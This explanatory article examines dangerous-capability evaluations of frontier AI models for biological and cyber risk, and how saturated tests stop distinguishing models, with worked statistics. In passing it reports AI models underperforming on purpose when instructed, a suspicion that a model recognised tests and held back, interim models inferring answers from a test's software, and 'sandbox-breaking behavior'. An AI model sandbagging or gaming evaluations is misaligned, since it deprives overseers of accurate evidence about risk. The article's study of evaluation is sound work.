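# What is lost when dangerous capability tests can no longer tell AI models apart

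## What are dangerous capability evaluations, and what happens when they saturate?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer system. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and publish results in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a model's release.

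Dangerous capability evaluations rest largely on voluntary promises. In September 2023, AI companies began publishing policies that commit them to test for certain abilities and add protections when they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview from the research group METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The most common worries are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

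### How developers test for dangerous abilities

The simplest evaluations are question sets. One in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 108 short-answer questions about published laboratory procedures. Each question contains a procedure with a serious mistake and a description of the failed result, and the model must explain how to fix the procedure. For comparison, OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs take the same test.

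Agent tasks give the model tools and time to work on a problem. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs one with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an undisclosed experiment. It has two hours and a graphics processor to predict the numbers for other sequences and design new sequences that would score highly. Dyno has given the same task to 57 human specialists. In cybersecurity, the classic agent task is "capture the flag", in which the model gets a computer with common hacking tools and must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text.

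In expert red teaming, specialists work through a harmful scenario with the model and rate its help. Anthropic's reviewers score "uplift", the advantage a person gains from the model, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model provides nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it provides rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The reviewers also rate whether the resulting plan would work, on a scale from 0 to 3.

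Trials with human participants measure what people achieve with a model's help. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, which suggests that the model closed most of the gap in expertise. However, all five teams had the model, so the exercise cannot show how they would have done without it. A strict uplift trial also includes a group that works without the model.

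Human trials take far more effort than running a question set, and Anthropic says it may skip them for models that do not push the frontier. Comparisons between one model and the next therefore depend mostly on automated tests, which a developer can rerun on every new model.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model can score nothing on a question it could have answered. Testers can correct for this by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals, or by calculating a refusal-adjusted score. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound. SecureBio, a nonprofit that writes and runs biological tests, leaves refused questions out of the calculation. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% without adjustment and 63.11% with OpenAI's adjustment.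 SecureBio tested a pre-release version with its own method and got 57.8%.

### From a test score to a safeguard

The same virology test shows how a score leads to a decision. A model earns credit for a response only if it picks every true statement from a list and no false one. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds the 30.8% to 31% and uses it as an indicative threshold, which is a score that a developer treats as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold.

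Answering questions about virology is much easier than producing a virus, so a high virology score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. OpenAI also considers three other tests of laboratory knowledge, red teaming, outside testing, and earlier studies of people in real laboratories. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The resulting risk rating, called the model's designation, determines which safeguards the model needs.

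Every step requires judgement. Anthropic uses the same virology test as OpenAI but sets its cutoff at the average expert's score, 22.1%, while OpenAI sets its cutoff at roughly the 80th percentile. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

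OpenAI requires safeguards for models it designates High or Critical. High means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which in biology means meaningfully helping a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Critical means that a model could open new routes, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or by completing the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development.

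Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons are similar to these. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can substitute for the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. For CB-1 models, Anthropic uses programs called real-time classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous content, limits who can be exempted from this screening, rewards people who report ways around the protections, and secures the models against theft.

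OpenAI's definitions may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published the following month, still uses High and Critical.

### Passing a threshold, running out of headroom, retiring a test

Whether a model passes a test's indicative threshold has little to do with whether the test is saturated. An indicative threshold is a score that a developer sets, often based on how humans score. A test is saturated for a group of models when the strongest of them score so close to its effective maximum that it no longer separates them. The test's headroom is the part that the best models still fail.

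*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) gives the most careful definition of saturation. A test is saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to distinguish from noise and their scores are close to the highest level anyone has observed. If the top models score about the same but are not near that level, the test has stagnated, and a better model may spread the scores out again. The definition does not depend on whether models match human experts, since models' scores can continue to diverge long after they surpass people. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 general language-model tests in the study were saturated.

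A third event is the retirement of a test, which happens for several reasons. The table shows four of the biological tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, with scores before any adjustment for refusals.

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's score | OpenAI's view of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 31% | 55.78% | In use |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% | 48.44% | May be near saturation; may retire it |
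| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 | In use |
| Picking out the protein that binds its target | 30% | 0.0% | Retired |

Astra scores far above the threshold on the virology questions but still fails more than four in ten, which nominally leaves plenty of room for higher scores. OpenAI does not list this test among those it suspects are saturated.

The virus-shell test is almost the reverse case. Astra scores below the threshold, but the test already fails to separate OpenAI's recent models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529 and Astra 0.528. This looks like what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A test may therefore no longer measure progress even if no model has crossed its threshold.

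OpenAI dropped the protein test even though scores still had room to rise. Each problem had exactly one right answer among five candidates. The model was not supposed to know this, but some interim versions inferred it from the name of a setting in the test's software. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past the screening of gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a high score would mean the designs worked in a real laboratory. That test was not saturated either, since Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten target pathogens.

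Sometimes all three events happen quickly to the same test. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI assembled 63 capture-the-flag challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the threshold for High and solved 96.7%, which OpenAI called saturation. The company had retired the set by the time of the Astra card in September 2026.

### Why the ceiling can lie below 100%

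A capture-the-flag set with a score of 96.7% is plainly saturated. OpenAI suspects that TroubleshootingBench might be saturated too, although the score there is only 48%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI testing, explains that tests in general can saturate well below their nominal maximum. Saturation depends instead on the effective maximum, the highest score that even a perfectly able model could expect to get.

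Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can get. If the answer key is wrong on five questions in a hundred, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, a test related to AI research, partly because a review found problems that no model could solve under the test's conditions.

Grading errors have the same effect. SEC-bench Pro measures whether a model can find security flaws in the engines that run code inside web browsers. OpenAI found that the test's public grading program could not accurately match a model's finding to the flaw in question. This artificially capped the scores, so OpenAI added a second AI agent to audit the results. Grading can also make scores too high. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which the model must turn a known flaw into a working attack, but OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old vulnerabilities inflated the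 result. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled.

Refusals can also have a large effect on scores. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge about biological threats, Astra scored 63.33% unadjusted and 90.00% with refusals counted as correct. Because it refused 16 questions, its unadjusted score could not have exceeded 73.3%, which is below the test's indicative threshold of 80%, however many answers it knew. The adjusted score may overstate the model's knowledge, because it counts those 16 questions as correct even if the model would have got them wrong.

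Nobody knows exactly where the effective maximum of a given test lies, so developers infer it from the pattern of scores. OpenAI first suspected that TroubleshootingBench was saturated when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, slightly below the older GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence, because scores would also stay flat if the newer model were no better at this skill. Akhtar and colleagues warn that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart in practice.

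### Why the higher rating becomes the default

Test designers try to choose tasks that any model capable of the dangerous activity could also do. If a model can't troubleshoot a routine laboratory procedure, it probably can't guide a novice through a much harder one. A low score is therefore useful evidence of safety, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because it might be excellent at troubleshooting on paper and still fail to get a novice through months of laboratory work. Anthropic, for example, describes its RNA design task as a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design novel biological sequences.

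A low score offers little reassurance if the testers failed to get the model to show what it can do, and OpenAI describes all its evaluation results as a lower bound on ability. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

Once a score is above the indicative threshold, the test can no longer help rule out the danger, and it could never prove the danger real. The developer still has to choose a rating, and both companies choose the higher one. OpenAI treats Astra "precautionarily" as High in biology, and adds that further studies in real laboratories might change that conclusion. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the CB-1 threshold, and "conservatively" treats it as if it does. Such a rating is a default designation,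 which the developer gives as a precaution because it cannot justify a lower one, without having shown that the model has the ability.

A designation can also rest on a demonstration, which became the basis for Astra's cybersecurity rating within a month. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. By September 3, it had watched the model discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and build a working attack from them without expert guidance, and it stated that the model met the threshold.

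A model can get a default designation without saturating a test. One that scores 56% on the virology test gets a default designation, just as a model at the ceiling does. But each designation covers a wide range of models. High covers every model from the first that OpenAI could not clear up to one that falls just short of Critical, and CB-1 covers a similarly wide range. Only the underlying test results can distinguish models within these ranges, and a saturated test gives the same result for all of them.

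Three comparisons depend on those results. Comparing a new model with its predecessors shows how fast dangerous capabilities are growing. Comparing different developers' models shows which is more dangerous, and so where weak safeguards would do the most harm. How far a model is from the next threshold, Critical or CB-2, indicates how long the current safeguards will be enough.

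## Which models now share the same ratings, and on what evidence?

Default designations go back to May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. At the time, the company's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, required tighter security against theft of the model and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but applied it because it could no longer rule out the danger, as it had for every earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at level 2.

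OpenAI followed within months. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology in July 2025, and GPT-5 in August. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had that level of capability.

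By July 2026 the default covered OpenAI's cheapest new model as well as its best. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three models: the flagship Sol, the less expensive Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and gave the same two ratings to the updated versions of Sol and Luna it released in August.

In May 2025, two models that one company released on the same day still received different ratings, but fourteen months later a flagship and a budget model were both rated "High". OpenAI did not think its three "High" models were equally capable, but the rating does not show how they differ. OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities, and it names Sol and Terra, but not Luna, as the models it serves with activation classifiers, which monitor a model during generation and can stop an unsafe answer.

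### The current ratings

The table gives the ratings of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, with those from earlier in 2026 for comparison. "Assumed" means that the developer gave the rating as a precaution.

| Model (2026) | Biology rating | Basis | Cybersecurity rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (July) | High | Assumed | High | Assumed |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | High | Assumed | Critical | Demonstrated |
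| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) | High | Stated as met, probably assumed | Critical | Stated as met, after GPT-6 Astra's demonstration |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | CB-1, short of CB-2 | Assumed | None | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | CB-1, short of CB-2 | Probably assumed | None | |

Each Claude pair is one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The rating therefore describes what the underlying model can do and gives little indication of what a given customer can get from it. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and pass the requests to an older model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less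 sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, though the company considers the new safeguards just as robust.

Two entries say "probably" because OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether it found that the models had reached the High threshold in biology or rated them High as a precaution. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) that both models "meet" the threshold. OpenAI used similar language in September, when it introduced its assessment of GPT-6 Astra by stating that the model "reaches" High in biology, then explained a few paragraphs later that it was treating the model as High out of precaution. The word "meet" could therefore describe a precaution too.

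The November test results don't demonstrate that a novice could make a weapon with GPT-6.2 Astra's help, and they give little reason to think that OpenAI had found proof of this in the meantime. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that scores on the tests OpenAI uses for its High threshold fell slightly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biology. The model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about virology and human pathogens, and worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. Another outside tester, Sequitur Research, did find large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, in which case the lower scores would be poor evidence about its ability.

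Anthropic's language varies in the same way. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, the company writes that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", though with some uncertainty. It is more hesitant in the detailed assessment, where it "conservatively" treats the model as CB-1. Someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake a precautionary rating for a finding.

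### How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated High in biology

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra shows what a default designation is based on. The company hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon is a lack of practical laboratory skill, including tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a procedure and seldom write down. It then uses four tests of that skill.

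| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests, but that count depends on how it treats refusals. On the raw scores, Astra also falls short on the tacit knowledge test, so it is above the threshold on only two. OpenAI has a good reason to adjust the scores, since Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests. Still, the adjusted figure is an upper bound, so "three out of four" is the most cautious reading of the evidence.

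OpenAI also suspects that two of the three passed tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, are saturated or close to it, and is considering retiring both. That would leave one test on which the model scored above the threshold and one on which it scored below. The two passes still count against clearing the model, because a score at a test's ceiling is above any lower threshold. Saturated tests can't show how far above the threshold the model is, but the High rating does not require that.

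Astra's failure on ProtocolQA is harder to reconcile with its rating. It scored about nine to thirteen points below the threshold, depending on the adjustment. If any dangerous model must be able to troubleshoot laboratory work, a clear failure on this test should count towards clearing Astra. OpenAI did not let it outweigh the other three results, and there is a case for that decision. The threshold is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but the High rating concerns help for novices, who could learn a good deal from an adviser not quite as good as the top fifth of experts.

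Oddly, Astra also did better on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, although human experts found TroubleshootingBench harder. Their 80th-percentile score was 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench and 54% on ProtocolQA. That gap is expected, because ProtocolQA contains glaring errors in common published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench contains errors, some of them subtle, in procedures that scientists transcribed from their own laboratory work and altered if they had come from a publication. Some ProtocolQA questions may have faulty answer keys, or the model's strengths may differ from a human scientist's. In either case, a threshold based on human scores is a rough guide to what a model can do for a novice.

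The thresholds come from small groups. Only twelve scientists took TroubleshootingBench, so its 80th percentile depends on the top two or three scores, and a different twelve might have moved it by several points. That probably would not change the outcome for Astra, which has a large margin, but it could for a weaker model that scores close to the threshold, such as a budget version.

There is even less evidence about chemical capability. OpenAI rates biological and chemical capability as one category, but it prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and it uses their results as indicators for the whole category. Astra's High rating therefore covers chemistry by extension from biology.

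OpenAI was more definite about the upper limit. Astra did not score above the indicative threshold on any of the company's four current tests for the Critical threshold in biology, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Higher scores are still possible on these tests. OpenAI placed Astra above the lower boundary, however, because it could not show that the model fell below it.

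### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic makes its decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Earlier versions tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to stop training or withhold a model if the safeguards were not ready in time. In the 2026 version, Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally. The new policy separates what Anthropic commits to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also relies more on Risk Reports, in which the company explains how dangerous it believes its models are and why it considers its protections adequate.

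Anthropic said it made the rewrite partly because the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Some models were clearly close to a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it. In biology, its main example, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low or that it was high. The company had supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the result was also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

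Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by applying the safeguards anyway. It also pointed out that governments and competitors have less reason to act when a company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold than when it can show that the model has. The original policy was based on the assumption that crossing a threshold would be a recognisable event, which might persuade others to adopt similar protections. Applying safeguards by default protects the developer's own product but doesn't give others clear evidence that a threshold has been crossed.

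The new policy also uses different thresholds. The threshold behind ASL-3 in 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, whereas CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic made further revisions after February. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A rating of "short of CB-2" from before the update may therefore not mean quite the same as one from after it, which would make it harder to track progress using the ratings.

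A written threshold also leaves much to the judgement of the people applying it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision that the newest Claude models do not reach CB-2, but complains that the company has not made clear what higher number would have changed its mind. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, against 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers cannot tell which of these measures would change Anthropic's decision, or at what value.

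### How far the ratings are identical

In cybersecurity, the ratings did separate OpenAI's models in 2026. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical, the highest level, and in September GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model on the strength of a demonstration. By mid-November new releases shared a rating again, since GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need a higher level, and outside tests show why. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier in cybersecurity, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The rating cannot help settle that disagreement because both models are Critical.

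The two GPT-6.2 models differ in a third category, AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI determined that Astra reaches the High threshold in this category and that Sol does not. A rating still distinguishes two models when the threshold falls between their capability levels.

Models from different companies share the same rating less often than it may seem, because the companies use different scales. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets levels in three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts nuclear and radiological risks in a separate group that needs more research before OpenAI can rate them. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" with an alert threshold below each, so it can flag a model as close to a level without placing it there. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are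 similar, but neither company has defined its level in terms of the other's, so a model rated High by OpenAI might not qualify as CB-1 if Anthropic tested it.

Anthropic's models have no cybersecurity rating to compare with OpenAI's, because Anthropic reports its cyber tests separately from the evaluations under its scaling policy and assigns no level to the results. The missing level clearly does not mean that its models are weak. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1. Someone who compared only official ratings would see "Critical" for OpenAI's model and no rating for Anthropic's, and could wrongly conclude that Anthropic's is safer.

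Shared ratings therefore occur mainly in biology, where OpenAI has rated every flagship since GPT-5 High. Models with that rating can differ considerably. SecureBio tests how well AI agents can rebuild published biological AI models from the papers that describe them. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% of the published performance, and a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% on the same six tasks. SecureBio reports that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across tasks, so it sometimes outperformed the originals. OpenAI rates all three models High in biology, along with Luna, the cheapest model it released in July.

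## What can a maximum score no longer tell us?

When models share a rating, only their test results can separate them. A test with headroom gives four kinds of information. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the security company Irregular, tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These scores show which model did better and by how much. Sol came out in July 2026 and Astra in September, so the scores also give a rate of change. If a developer had set an indicative threshold at 60 challenges, the scores would also show that Astra exceeded it by 26.

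A test loses this information gradually as scores approach the maximum. The distance between models becomes unreliable first, along with the rate of change, which is a distance divided by time. The order of the best models is lost later, when their scores differ by no more than the noise. Even a perfect score still shows that a model is above a threshold by at least some minimum amount, but it does not show the full margin.

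Anthropic found that on 35 hacking challenges from a test called Cybench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89%, Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved 100%. The test clearly puts the last two ahead of Opus 4.5, but it can't show by how much, or which of the two is better.

### Why equal progress looks smaller near the top

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates test takers' ability and the difficulty of tasks on one scale. It shows how quickly scores become less informative about ability as they approach the maximum. Examiners have long used it for people, and researchers now apply it to AI models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether transcripts of solved tasks reveal differences in ability that the scores no longer show.

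In the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, the chance of success p depends only on the model's ability θ minus the task's difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The scale's unit is the logit, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Suppose a developer releases six models, each one logit more able than the last, and tests them all on the same 100 equally difficult tasks.

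| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Expected score | Gain in points | Information per task | Standard error of ability (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 0.018 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 | 0.007 | 1.23 |

Someone who looked only at the scores would think that progress had almost stopped, although every step was the same size.

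Other fields call this a ceiling effect, and it is common. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, cite a study that found ceiling effects in at least half of one family of memory tests. *The Harris hip score*, a review of a scoring system for hip patients, notes that a patient may keep improving without the test detecting it.

A ceiling also distorts comparisons between groups that start at different levels. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* describes a simulation in which obesity had no effect on how much patients gained from surgery. When the researchers added an artificial ceiling, the measured gains shrank for patients who were already near the top. The same would happen if one AI developer improved its model from 50% to 73% and another from 95% to 98%. The first would seem to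 have made far more progress, although both gained one logit in the table.

The last two columns show how precisely the test measures each model. On n equally difficult tasks, one extra logit of ability raises the expected number of successes by about n × p(1−p). Chance makes the number of successes vary too, with a standard deviation of √(n × p(1−p)). Dividing the noise by the effect gives the standard error of the ability estimate, which is its typical error:

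standard error = 1 / √(n × p(1−p))

Each task therefore contributes p(1−p) to the precision of the estimate, which statisticians call the task's information. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times less, because the model was almost certain to succeed and the tester learns very little when it does. On 100 tasks, the standard error rises from 0.2 logits for a model that solves half of them to about 1.0 for a model that solves 99%. A tester would need roughly 2,500 tasks at 99% to match the precision of 100 tasks at 50%. A shortage of tasks that the strongest models fail also helps explain why METR's estimates for those models have such wide intervals.

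Real tests contain tasks of different difficulty, so their information runs out in stages. *ExploitBench* (2026) introduced the test on which Astra later scored 100%. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for 16 steps on the way to a complete attack. All nine models in the paper reached the flawed code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, so that step hardly separated them, but the last step, running arbitrary code, still did. Mythos Preview managed it on 18 bugs, while the eight publicly available models could not reliably escape the engine's sandbox, which comes earlier in the attack. A success rate of 18 in 41 gives almost the maximum information per task. By September, Astra had reached the maximum score on that step too.

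The calculation assumes that every task is solvable. If faulty answer keys cap the score at 95%, the formula would place a flawless model only 2.9 logits above the difficulty of the tasks, though its ability could be far higher.

### How many tasks it takes to tell two models apart

Suppose one model's true success rate is 98% and another's is 99%. The difference looks trivial, but the second model fails half as often, a gap of about 0.70 logits. Testers usually want a false alarm rate of at most 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. If each model attempts its own set of independent tasks, the number each needs is approximately:

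n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For success rates of 98% and 99%, this gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 tasks per model. The same difference of 0.70 logits, centred on 50%, would produce success rates of 41.3% and 58.7%. Results vary more near 50%, but the gap between the scores is 17 times as large, so about 125 tasks per model are enough.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are rarely big enough for the harder comparison. OpenAI's tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, TroubleshootingBench has 156, and the virology test has 322. The two larger tests could detect a gap of this size if the models scored around 50%, but all three are far too small when scores are near the maximum.

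Testers can do better by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the answers task by task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that this reduces noise when the models tend to find the same questions hard. In the most favourable case, the better model solves everything the weaker one solves, plus half of the tasks the weaker one misses. Even then, telling 98% from 99% takes roughly 780 shared tasks.

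Related tasks make the problem worse, because a model that solves one will probably solve the others too. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as dividing the number of tasks by nine.

This could matter for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra clearly ranks higher, but it failed only about two of the 262 challenges, so the estimate of its lead depends heavily on those two. The challenges also come from only 19 original programs. If that clustering tripled the standard error, the test would be about as precise as one with 29 independent tasks.

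Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 thirty attempts at each of the 35 Cybench challenges and gave Mythos Preview ten. Repeated attempts show how reliably a model solves those challenges, but not how it would do on harder ones.

### What a perfect score proves

The usual formula for the error of a test score is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. When a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the testers knew its success rate exactly. Bowyer and colleagues use this case to show why the formula is unsuitable for small tests. It also fails in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time.

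A better approach is to ask how weak a model could be and still get a perfect score with reasonable luck. Suppose a model solves all 41 independent tasks in a test. If its true success rate were 90%, it would do this only about 1% of the time, and at 93%, about 5% of the time. By convention, testers rule out success rates that would produce the result less than 5% of the time, so they can be 95% confident that the true rate is above about 93%. The two alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian calculation, give almost the same lower limit.

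The perfect score sets no upper limit on the model's ability. A model with a true success rate of 99% would get a perfect score about 66% of the time, and one with a rate of 99.9% would get it about 96% of the time. A success rate of 93% corresponds to an ability 2.6 logits above the difficulty of the tasks, and the model's true ability could be anywhere above that.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities supports a weaker conclusion. OpenAI gave full credit for a vulnerability if any of five attempts succeeded in running arbitrary code. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, a model that succeeded on only 41% of single attempts would have a 93% chance of at least one success in five, so the lower limit on Astra's single-attempt success rate is about 41%. Astra may also have been familiar with old vulnerabilities, which weakens the conclusion further.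 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so the test cannot show how much more Astra could do with extra effort.

School examiners have faced the same problem for decades. *Why was my student's scale score higher than the most difficult item*, a help page from the Australian testing organisation ACER, tells teachers that the ability estimate is less certain when a student answers every question correctly, because the test gives very little evidence of what the student cannot do. In item response theory, the best-fitting ability estimate for a perfect score is infinite. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) reviews ways to replace it with a finite number.

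One common method subtracts half a point from a perfect score before estimating ability, and another subtracts a quarter of a point. On a 41-task test, a perfect score therefore places the test taker either 4.4 or 5.1 logits above the difficulty of the tasks, depending only on the method. Someone who missed one task would be 3.7 logits above. Wright suggests adding at least one logit when a test taker misses no tasks instead of one, and wants a convincing justification for adding more than 1.2.

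These methods assume that the test was chosen to suit the test taker, so they treat a perfect score as a sign that the test taker's ability is probably just above the test's range. That assumption is reasonable for a pupil taking a test designed for the right school year, but much less so for a new AI model taking a test designed around an old one. New models can outgrow a test within months, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the capture-the-flag challenges that GPT-5.3 Codex had rarely solved.

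### How common is saturation?

The best count comes from Akhtar and colleagues, who examined 60 widely used text-based tests of general ability. For each test, they took the scores of the top five models and divided the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error of that gap. They then converted the result, R, into an index:

S = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation, and values of 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 tests, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 that were very high.

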